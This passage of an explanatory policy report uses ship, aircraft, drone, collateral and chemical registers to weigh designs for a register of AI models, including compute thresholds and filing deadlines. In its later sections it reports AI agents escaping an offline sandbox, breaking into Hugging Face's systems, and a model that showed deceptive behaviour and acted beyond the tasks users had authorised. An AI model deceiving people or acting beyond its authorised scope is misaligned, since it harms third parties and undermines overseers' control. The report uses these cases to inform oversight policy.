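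Northbank could have avoided the problem by registering a prospective interest before it paid out money. Once the parties complete the loan, the lender's priority dates from that earlier registration. Lenders can also agree to change their order of priority, and a country can declare that certain claims, such as those for unpaid wages or repairs, outrank registered interests.

The priority rule only ranks valid claims against each other. The International Registry doesn't check that the airline owned the aircraft or that the loan agreement was valid. The other party to the deal must consent to the registration, which makes it harder for a stranger to register a false claim.

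### Staying the same ship or aircraft

A register works only if two people using it years apart can tell that they are dealing with the same thing. Sale and renaming cause few difficulties, because the permanent number doesn't depend on the name or the owner. Rebuilding is harder to handle, because enough repairs can replace most of the original material.

S&P Global, which issues ship identification numbers for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), assigns each number to the whole hull or the greater part of the hull that encloses the machinery space. If a shipyard replaces the bow or adds a new middle section, the number stays with the part around the engine room.

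S&P Global's rule matters most when a yard joins two ships. Maritime Reporter (1998) described how a Canadian yard made the *Canadian Transfer* from two Great Lakes vessels. The engine-room portion came from the *Canadian Explorer*, and the cargo hold, wheelhouse and unloading gear came from the *Hamilton Transfer*. The yard built a new 24-foot section to connect them. Under the rule, the ship's number would come from the *Canadian Explorer*, even though someone looking at the cargo equipment might reasonably have called the ship a rebuilt *Hamilton Transfer*.

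An aircraft's tail mark is less permanent than a ship's number. It changes when the aircraft moves to another country's register, and the FAA can later give an old N-number to a different aircraft. The manufacturer's name, model and serial number identify the aircraft permanently, and a lender must enter these details in the International Registry. US rules require the aircraft to carry them on a fireproof plate, and forbid mechanics to move the plate to another aircraft. An aircraft keeps its serial number even if an airline replaces the engines, seats and much of the skin.

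These rules are somewhat arbitrary. A ship's engine room is not inherently more essential to it than its cargo hold, and restorers have sometimes rebuilt almost an entire wartime aircraft around an original plate and a few surviving parts. But a registrar only needs to choose a part that owners rarely replace, that an inspector can find, and that can be in only one ship or aircraft at a time.

### When the entry is wrong

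GAO's study of American aircraft registration provides the best evidence on how a register can fail. The FAA checked that applications were complete and consistent, but generally accepted what applicants certified about themselves. It didn't verify their identities or collect dates of birth or driving licence numbers.

In one case, an aircraft broker filed forged bills of sale for more than 20 aircraft. He then used the FAA's registration certificates to apply for a $3 million loan, pledging 22 aircraft that neither he nor his company owned. The bank took more than a year to discover the fraud. One of the real owners couldn't fly his aircraft for two years because it was registered in the broker's name. The bank evidently found the certificates convincing, although federal law provides that registration isn't evidence of ownership in a dispute about it.

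In another case, someone registered an aircraft to a company whose two listed members were a victim of identity theft and "John Doe". The registration lasted about a year, until investigators looked into the aircraft's flights abroad.

Wrong addresses and hidden owners are a more routine problem. GAO found over 2,000 entries, about 1% of the addresses it examined, that gave a mail drop and no physical address. About 2,300 aircraft belonged to likely shell companies, and another 3,300 to trusts whose main beneficiaries were foreigners. These figures don't measure the rate of fraud, because such arrangements are often lawful and GAO chose its fraud cases to illustrate weaknesses. But even with a complete entry, an official may not know who controls the aircraft.

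Low fees partly explain why the FAA did little to verify registration applications. The fee had been $5 since 1964, which GAO calculated would be $41 in 2019 dollars. At $5 each, the roughly 71,000 applications the FAA received in 2018 would bring in about $355,000, which leaves little for checking them. FAA officials told GAO they had the authority to collect information for verification but lacked the tools and resources to use it.

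GAO made 15 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Four years later, GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) reported that 12 remained open, including key ones on collecting data to verify applicants' identities. The delay supports Guha and colleagues' concern that a government may create a register and then fail to maintain it properly. It also suggests that if an AI register started with unchecked filings, adding verification later may be hard.

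Permanent numbers can also be obtained by fraud or stolen. IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, reported that the research group C4ADS had found at least 11 ships involved in schemes to obtain fraudulent IMO registrations. One existing ship acquired a new identity as a "newly built" vessel. Lloyd's List, a shipping news service, described a tanker that reappeared under the number of the *Pedrot*, which had gone for scrap in 2018. The stolen number would have passed the arithmetic check above, but an inspector who boarded the tanker could compare its hull, engine and builder's details with the *Pedrot*'s records.

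### What the registers rely on

That inspection is possible because there is a ship to board. The legal rules also depend on physical facts. Norway can insist that Malta delete a ship from its register because the same hull can't be two ships. Northbank and Southbank need a priority rule because they can't both take and sell the airliner. They would have much less to dispute if each could have its own airliner at no extra cost.

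Registration is also easier to enforce because land stays in one jurisdiction, and ships and aircraft must eventually use a port or airport, where officials can inspect or detain them. All three are expensive enough that owners want secure title and lenders want to register their claims. Officials don't need to pursue the lenders, because an unregistered mortgage may be worthless.

A model's weights fit these conditions poorly:

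| Physical fact | What it does for a register | Does it hold for a model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One object | An entry can refer to a single thing with a single history | No. Anyone with the file can make identical working copies |
| In one place | Officials know where to inspect or seize it | No. Copies can run in several countries at once |
| Costly to make | Makers are few, and owners have a reason to register | Only for the original. Training is expensive but copying is cheap |
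| Hard to hide | Outsiders can notice an unregistered one | Mostly no. A large training run needs a lot of hardware, but the saved file doesn't |

A training run would be easier for a registrar to find than the model file it produces. To repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in 90 days, a developer would need about 14,000 chips running day and night, and a registrar could hope to find a building full of chips much as a port official finds a ship. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

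## Lighter rules for small boats, drones, ordinary goods and lower-risk AI

The portable drive itself, like most things people own, appears in no public register. If two people dispute who owns a drive or a sofa, courts usually presume that the person holding it is the owner until someone else proves a better claim. The French Civil Code has a very strong version of this rule, under which possession of movable goods counts as title.

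Possession is weak evidence, since thieves have it too. But disputes over ordinary goods are rare and the sums are small, so a register would cost more than it saved. A simple test captures this. An entry is worth making when:

p × L × s > c

Here p is the chance that the thing will be involved in a loss or dispute while the entry lasts, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of that loss people would avoid because they could trace the thing or its owner. The cost of the entry, c, includes the owner's time and the registry's work, so a fee that only pays for that work adds nothing to c.

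If an $800 laptop had a 1 in 500 chance of ending up in a dispute that a register entry would settle completely, the entry would save $1.60 on average. If each entry cost $10 in time and processing, laptop owners as a group would be better off without the register.

It also matters who would bear the loss. An owner or lender who stands to lose money has a reason to register voluntarily. If strangers would bear the loss, the owner has little reason to register, so the law has to require it.

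### Small boats

The United States has separate systems for these two situations. The Coast Guard keeps the national ship register, and entering a vessel in it is called documentation. Vessels of at least five net tons that belong to US citizens are eligible. Net tons, like gross tonnage, measure volume, and boats longer than about 25 feet are usually large enough. Documentation is compulsory for vessels of that size that fish commercially or carry goods or passengers between US ports. It is optional for pleasure yachts, but many owners choose it because their bank wants to record a mortgage.

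Smaller boats mostly come under state numbering. Federal law requires any undocumented boat with an engine, whatever its price, to carry a number from the state where the owner mainly uses it. A $500 boat with an outboard motor needs a number, but a $30,000 racing dinghy without an engine doesn't, unless the state has a stricter rule. An engine is only a rough sign that a boat can injure a swimmer and leave quickly, but an officer can see it from the shore.

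### Drones

In 2015, the FAA expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones in a single year. Its paper-based aircraft register could not cope with that many, so it opened a simpler online one. These are the current cut-offs, according to FAA's *How to Register Your Drone* and FAA's *Aircraft Registration*:

| Drone | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less, for recreation only | Nothing |
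| More than 0.55 but less than 55 pounds, for recreation only | Pay $5 every three years for one number, which goes on every drone they own |
| Less than 55 pounds, for business or other uses | Pay $5 per drone every three years, with a separate number for each |
| 55 pounds or more | Use the traditional aircraft register |

A hobbyist's number therefore identifies the drone's owner. A police officer who finds a crashed drone can learn whose it is, but can't tell from the number alone which of the owner's drones it is. The form now also asks for the make, the model and any serial number for Remote ID, a system by which drones broadcast their identity and position in flight.

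Only straightforward owners can use the online register. Trusts must still register on paper because, as the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) explained, people have used trusts to hide who really owns an aircraft.

The 250-gram limit came from a task force that advised the FAA. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the task force started from a study of head injuries, which found that an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing someone it hits on the head. A 250-gram drone flying at 25 metres per second has almost exactly that much:

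½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

The task force then estimated how often drones fail and assumed they were flying over crowded cities. This gave 4.7 × 10^-8 deaths on the ground per flight hour, or about one death every 21 million hours. The legal publication Lawfare noted that this risk falls between that of commercial air transport and that of general aviation, and that the task force gave no figures for other weights. Readers therefore can't tell whether a 500-gram limit would also have been acceptable.

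Weight is also an incomplete measure of the harm a drone can do. In comments to the FAA, an association of crop-spraying pilots pointed out that a mallard duck weighing 1.6 to 3.5 pounds can break through the windshield of a farm aircraft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that smaller drones are better for spying. Many hobbyists wanted the rule to depend on what a drone can do, such as fly out of its operator's sight. The task force kept to weight because it thought a more complicated rule might discourage people from registering.

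It is hard to say whether the drone register passes the cost test. FAA economists Morris and Thurston (2015) estimated in *Interim Final Rule Regulatory Evaluation* that a paper registration took the owner 30 minutes and cost the agency $22, or about $34 in total including the value of the owner's time. They estimated that a hobbyist could finish the online form in five minutes, which they valued at about $1.60. They expected the online system to cost the government and owners a combined $56 million through 2020, or roughly $3.90 for each of the 14.4 million expected registrations.

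But Morris and Thurston did not quantify the safety benefit. They showed that an online register was cheaper than a paper one, and left open whether hobbyists should have to register. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that the FAA had left out the obvious alternative of registering business drones online and continuing to exempt hobbyists. By the FAA's estimates, this would have had the lowest quantifiable costs.

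By the economists' estimates, hobbyists would spend about $7 million worth of time on registrations and renewals through 2020. In June 2015, a drone forced firefighting aircraft to abandon a mission over a California wildfire, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000. Registration would have to prevent roughly 460 or more abandoned missions like this to offset the value of the hobbyists' time. By August that year, the US Forest Service had counted only 13 fires with suspected drone interference.

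So the case for registering hobbyists depends on preventing rarer and more serious accidents. A drone may have caused one that July by delaying firefighting aircraft for 20 minutes. Officers at the scene thought they could otherwise have stopped the fire at less than 100 acres, but it spread to a highway and burned 20 vehicles. A registration number helps identify a drone's owner only if someone recovers the drone, but the FAA also hoped to prevent accidents by showing every new owner the safety rules during registration.

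The cost estimates also depended on a poor forecast, so much of the claimed savings was for paperwork on drones that never appeared. The FAA expected about 2.5 million registrations of non-hobby drones in 2017 alone. At the end of May 2018, it counted 218,033 non-hobby drones and 936,957 hobbyists.

John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, D.C., also challenged the register in court, without a lawyer, and won. A 2012 law said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that an older law already required all aircraft to register, and that it was only starting to enforce that law against hobbyists. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, rejected this argument. The court held that the requirement was a new rule because it imposed forms, fees and possible prison sentences on people who previously had no obligations to the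 agency, and struck it down for model aircraft. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might improve safety, but left any change in the law to Congress.

Congress restored the rule within months, in a defence spending law. Garland (2018) recounted this in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* while rejecting a second challenge by Taylor, this time to the rules for operating drones. An agency that wants to extend an old registration duty to millions of new owners may therefore need clear permission from the legislature, even if the form takes only five minutes.

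### Goods that back a loan

Lenders need information about far more goods than any office could list individually, so American states file notices under the borrower's name. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some form, a bank that lends against a bakery's oven files a short notice that names the bakery and the bank and indicates which property backs the loan. The notice needn't include the loan agreement, the amount or a serial number. One notice can cover everything the bakery owns, including ovens it buys later. It normally lasts five years, and the bank can renew it.

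The law sets no minimum value, but it exempts cases where a filing would be wasteful. A shop that sells a household a refrigerator on credit doesn't have to file to protect its claim to the refrigerator from the household's other creditors. Someone who buys a refrigerator from a dealer in the ordinary way doesn't have to search the filings, because the buyer normally takes it free of any claim by the dealer's bank.

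Under this design, the bank can lose its priority if it misspells the borrower's name and a standard search under the correct name doesn't find the notice. An AI register that listed developers instead of models would have the same weakness, particularly if a developer changed its name or worked through subsidiaries.

### Chemicals in steps

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, adjusts the length of the entry. McKernon and colleagues mention that it covers substances made in or imported into the EU above one tonne a year. What a company has to file then rises with its yearly tonnage:

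| Tonnes per company per year | Main information in the registration |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Identity, uses, physical properties and, for many substances, basic tests such as toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also longer studies, including a 90-day toxicity study |
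| 1,000 or more | Also further studies of long-term effects, such as those on reproduction |

Companies submit proposals to the European Chemicals Agency before running the animal studies that the two highest bands add, so that the agency can prevent unnecessary tests. They can also avoid some studies when they have other adequate evidence.

Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how many people a chemical might reach but a poor guide to how poisonous it is, so REACH has stricter rules for some hazardous substances. When the EU phased in the system, companies had until 2018 to register most existing substances they made in small quantities, but only until 2010 to register known or presumed carcinogens made in quantities of one tonne or more. The 2010 deadline also applied to substances made in thousands of tonnes. Some of the most worrying substances also need authorisation, which can apply below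 one tonne.

### Choices for AI below the frontier

Between them, these systems offer lawmakers a choice of four designs:

| Design | Existing example | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Light hobby drones | A small general-purpose model that comes with a description |
| One entry per owner | Hobbyists' heavier drones; loan filings | A company with many minor variants of a model |
| One entry per item | Business drones; motorboats | A tool that a public agency uses in its decisions |
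| More information in steps | REACH | Frontier developers of different sizes |

A model that is exempt from registration can still have public documentation. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. No office has to process these cards, which saves administrative work but also means that a wrong or missing card may go unnoticed.

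One entry per owner would suit a company that adapts a small model for each of its 300 customers. If each entry cost $200, the company would pay $200 instead of the $60,000 needed to register every model separately, and an injured customer could still find out whom to contact. But officials would not know how many variants existed, and if one was faulty, they would have to rely on the company's own records to find the others.

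Separate entries make more sense for public agencies. McKernon and colleagues describe New York City's register of algorithmic tools, which began with a mayoral order in 2019. It covers tools that rely on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and materially affect the public. Each entry named the agency and the tool, and gave the tool's purpose, general function and date of first use. The city later added details about the training data, the type of model and whether the tool stored identifying information.

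The amount of computation doesn't matter for New York's register. A simple statistical tool that ranks families for home visits could cost very little to build, yet its mistakes would affect people who never chose to use it. Such tools are limited in number, and an agency already knows which ones it has bought, so registering one should take little work. Inclusion in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems also depends mainly on what a system is used for.

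California's law on frontier models is closer to REACH. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must publish a basic report that gives a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

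REACH's steps at least follow a rough measure of exposure, whereas California's extra step depends on what the company can afford. If a start-up and a large company released equally dangerous models, the public would learn less about the start-up's. The lighter treatment spares smaller developers paperwork, as Guha and colleagues wanted, but it is a concession to the cost of filing and doesn't reflect how dangerous a model is.

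### When a cheap model is hazardous

The cost test can be applied to models too, although nobody has good values for its inputs. The figures below are invented to show how it works:

| | General model, $100 million to train | Shop chatbot, $2,000 to adapt | Biology model, $50,000 to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious loss (p) | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Size of the loss (L) | $200 million | $10,000 | $10 billion |
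| Share avoided by tracing (s) | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected saving (p × L × s) | $200,000 | $10 | $100,000 |
| Cost of an entry (c) | $100,000 | $200 | $5,000 |
| Worth registering? | Yes | No | Yes |

The possible losses from the general model and the chatbot are about what their prices would suggest. The biology model costs a two-thousandth as much as the general model, but the loss it might contribute to is fifty times larger. A register that used market value as its cut-off would leave the biology model out, as would one that used only the compute threshold for frontier models.

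Bigger ships and aircraft usually cost more and do more damage when they crash, so value and hazard tend to rise together. The link is weaker for software. McKernon and colleagues warn that specialised models can be much smaller than general ones and still have dangerous abilities. Their lower threshold of 10^23 operations covers nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. It applies to models trained mainly on data from these fields and to any model shown to make dangerous work in them easier.

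This resembles the extra rules for carcinogens under REACH and is better than lowering the threshold for everyone. But the argument for it is fragile. In the biology example, with the other figures unchanged, registration is worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 20,000. Experts could easily disagree about whether the true chance is ten times higher or lower than that.

The value of s may be even more doubtful. A person who trains a model to make a weapon won't register it. An entry would help mainly when an honest developer's model turned out to be dangerous and officials needed to contact the developer before many people had obtained copies. If the weights were already public, knowing who made them might prevent very little of the loss.

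American rules on dangerous pathogens target hazard more directly, by regulating listed substances regardless of their price. As McKernon and colleagues describe, organisations that handle these substances must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. They disclose who has access and what security they have, inspectors confirm what they report, and key staff undergo background checks. A list works because a laboratory normally knows which pathogens it holds, but an AI developer may discover that its model has a dangerous ability only after training and testing it.

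## What would be registered, when, and above what size

If a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, a register that requires proof of danger will record the model late. Lawmakers who want earlier registration have to base the duty to register on something officials can observe sooner, such as the training run, the company or the data center. They also need to set a deadline and a size below which registration isn't required.

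### Run, model, developer or hardware

| Entry | What officials learn | Who can supply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Who is training something large, when, and with how much compute | The developer, and partly the cloud company that rents out the chips | What the model will be able to do, and later improvements to it |
| Finished model | Its name, size, test results and intended uses | For most fields, only the developer | Models that never reach the registration stage, and risks from combining models |
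| Developer | Whom to contact, plus whatever the law makes companies report about their work | The developer, with its accounts as evidence | Small companies and individuals |
| Chips or data centre | How much computing capacity exists, where it is and who controls it | The owner or the chip seller | What the chips are computing |

Hardware is the easiest of these to find. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it focused on companies it knew had enough chips.

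But the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that 40% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models for release, and the rest to serving customers, running experiments and other work. They note that estimates vary widely, and one puts training's share in 2024 at 90%.

A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. If the owner updated the data centre's registry entry twice a year, the entry would look the same whether the chips had completed seven such runs between updates or none.

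Officials can learn from a training run's entry what the chips are for. A cloud company can check part of the entry, because the number of chips it rented out and the length of the rental limit how much compute the run could have used. Deciding where one run stops and another starts is difficult. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), by further training its V3 model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model. If a register of runs did the same, R1 would have no separate entry.

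### Registering companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any one model. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They discuss regulation in general, from disclosure duties to nuclear-style supervision, but their argument also bears on what a register should include.

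They also argue that it's hard to say when a developer has made a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. A strict definition would require a filing for every small tweak, while a loose one could miss a change that matters. The law doesn't need a definition if the duty falls on the company. The developer could report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to raise the risk substantially.

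They also point to dangers that would not appear in a registry entry for any model. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A developer might also create a risk by letting a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons interact with a weaker model that knows about them.

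Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with financial firms. They think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's financial product than a drug, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company. Regulators can assess drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

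One sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so the register would be short. A company could try to avoid registering by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators and courts already have ways of treating related companies as one. With so few companies involved, officials would probably notice the attempt.

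McKernon and colleagues published their proposal ten months before this paper, so they don't respond to it directly, but their reasons for tracking models still apply. With only a list of companies, the two hospitals in the earlier example would have no common name for the model they were reporting. Model entries could also help officials forecast what the next models will be able to do by showing how abilities have changed with size and compute. Under McKernon and colleagues' rule for grouping versions into families, someone would still have to decide when a new version belongs in a new family, but a mistake there would do less harm than leaving a model out.

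A bigger weakness of registering only large companies is that it leaves out dangerous models made by anyone else. The $50,000 biology model from the earlier example cost 1/20,000 of the $1 billion cut-off. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they don't have a very good way to regulate those models.

The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would cover all the risky activities of any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. New York and California similarly define a large frontier developer by both compute and revenue. A register could have one page per company, with its models listed underneath. The hospitals would then have a name to look up, and officials would still have somewhere to record problems that don't belong to any single model.

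### Before training, at a threshold or before release

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100 chips, again at half their peak speed. The run takes about 140 days and passes 10^26 operations on day 47. The developer then tests the model for four months and releases it around day 260. A law could require registration before day 1, soon after day 47 or just before day 260.

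Before training, the developer can give the planned compute, the kinds of data and the expected finishing date, but no test results. Just before release it can fill in the whole form, but by then officials have gone more than eight months without knowing about the model.

Requiring registration when a run crosses a threshold can mean registering at the start, if the duty also applies once the developer knows the run will cross it. Under the EU's AI Act, as summarised on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the compute threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The developer in this example knows from its own plan that the run will cross the threshold, so its two weeks would start long before day 47.

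The next table applies the three deadlines to four cases, including two from OpenAI in 2026.

| Case | Entry before training? | Entry on crossing a compute threshold? | Entry before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run abandoned partway | Yes | Only if it had crossed, or the law looks ahead | No |
| Model used only inside the company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research prototype in the July incident | If it needed a large new run | If it used enough compute | No |
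| GPT-6.1 Astra | If it needed a large new run | If it used enough compute | Only if the deadline was well before launch |

A register of planned runs would need a way to close the entry for an abandoned run, or it would fill up with runs that never finished. The entry would also need to note whether the developer kept the weights, because developers save copies during training and an abandoned run can still leave a usable model. Such a run can also cause trouble before it ends. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026 in which an agent that should have worked offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

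Models used only inside a company can matter as much as released ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets but never releases it. A registration deadline tied to release would never apply to that model, even though it affects people outside the company.

The July incident shows that a model can cause harm without being released. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in what OpenAI (2026) called a security incident during model evaluation. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune (2026) reported that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, and that OpenAI had deactivated the prototype without publicly naming it. If developers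 had to register models only before releasing them, officials would have had no entry for the prototype to match with reports of the incident.

Registering the prototype before training would have given officials a name and a contact, but no warning of the behaviour behind the incident. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI found that this behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose could easily have missed it. A duty to report dangerous tendencies promptly would have been more likely to alert officials, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the behaviour at the time.

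European officials heard about the incident without a register. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters report, Commission officials said OpenAI voluntarily informed them before it went public. A legal duty to inform them would have mattered more if the company had been less cooperative.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company shelved the launch in late September after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. If the law had required registration two months before release, OpenAI would have had to file by the start of September, but it would not have had to file at all if the deadline had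 been launch day.

Officials might still want an entry for GPT-6.1 Astra, because shelving a release doesn't delete the weights or stop staff from using the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but that doesn't establish what bar it sets for internal use.

A register of developers would have included OpenAI throughout, and the regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest could cover all four cases. A register of models could cover nearly as much if developers filed a short entry before training, added test results as they got them, and recorded when they abandoned or deleted a model. But if OpenAI made the prototype or GPT-6.1 Astra by further training an existing model, the extra training may have been too small to require a new entry, and OpenAI would then have to update the existing model's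 entry.

### Training compute as the dividing line

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Kumar and Manning explain that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and is easier to measure than other things that go into a model.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Heim and Koessler to compare three possible thresholds. A threshold of 10^26 operations, which it places above the frontier, would cover models with new abilities that are hard to predict. At 10^25, some of the models might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but could burden developers unnecessarily.

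Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, was a prominent critic of compute thresholds. Her lab argued that better data, better optimisation and new designs can all improve a model without more compute, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and noted that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure.

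In September 2024, OpenAI gave the critics a good example when it introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models above 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed the bill that same month.

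Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and ability because they also perform better when given more computation at the time of use. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning may let it solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

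Reinforcement learning is a further problem because it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. An estimate based only on the size of the model and its pre-training data would leave out the compute used in post-training.

Better training methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Suppose the requirement falls to a third each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, well below even the European threshold. "Effective compute" is a measure that adjusts for these improvements, but to use it in law, officials would have to estimate how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers keep those secret. Distillation can also keep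 a capable model below the threshold, because the parent model's compute doesn't count.

A fixed threshold can miss small models with strong abilities while covering a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Covering too many models matters less for a register than for a licensing scheme, so missing capable small models is the more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, though, that nobody has found a model property that is a better proxy than compute. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to look at first, as long as officials don't assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

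### How many models would cross the line

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, though some of the other models have no numerical estimate.

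These figures are uncertain because developers publish so little. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred several of the others from the models' scores on standard tests, and when it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Compulsory filings would replace many of these estimates with figures that the developer could be penalised for falsifying.

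In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. These are cumulative totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| By the end of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI separately projects around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, or between about 10 and 80 depending on how investment and the number of developers grow. By 2030 it projects 235, with a low scenario of 61 and a high one of 528. The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both may also undercount, because the database is incomplete.

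Both papers warn that regulators may struggle with so many models. That worry is reasonable if officials have to audit each one, but much less so if they only keep a basic register. If developers confirmed 81 entries twice a year, the registry would receive 162 filings a year, or about three a week. If every variant needed its own entry and each model had fifty variants, as GPT-3 did, those 81 entries would become 4,050, which is a good reason to group variants into families.

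McKernon and colleagues propose a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for specialised models, which would be much harder to manage if it applied to all models. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were likely above that level, fewer than half of which were prominent enough for its database of notable models. Limiting the rule to models with hazardous training data or abilities would exclude many of these, but officials would first have to find out which models it covered.

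Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. For instance, a regulator could reset it every three months to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. After Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model the size of GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to be registered, but one the size of GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not. Their median forecast is that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

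A threshold that moves with the size of the largest training run would keep officials' workload steady, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer because another company has trained a larger one. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret, so a moving threshold works better once a register exists.

### Revenue, spending and capability

Revenue and research spending are easier to check than compute because large companies already have audited accounts. But the two measures can give different results. A start-up that spends $2 billion on training before it sells anything would meet the $1 billion spending test but not a $500 million revenue test. Spending is a better guide to who might soon build a frontier model, and revenue to who can afford to fill in a longer form.

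A capability threshold targets dangerous capabilities directly. OpenAI already uses one in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that determines its precautions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. If the August statement had triggered registration, officials would have had 27 days' notice of the release but no notice before training.

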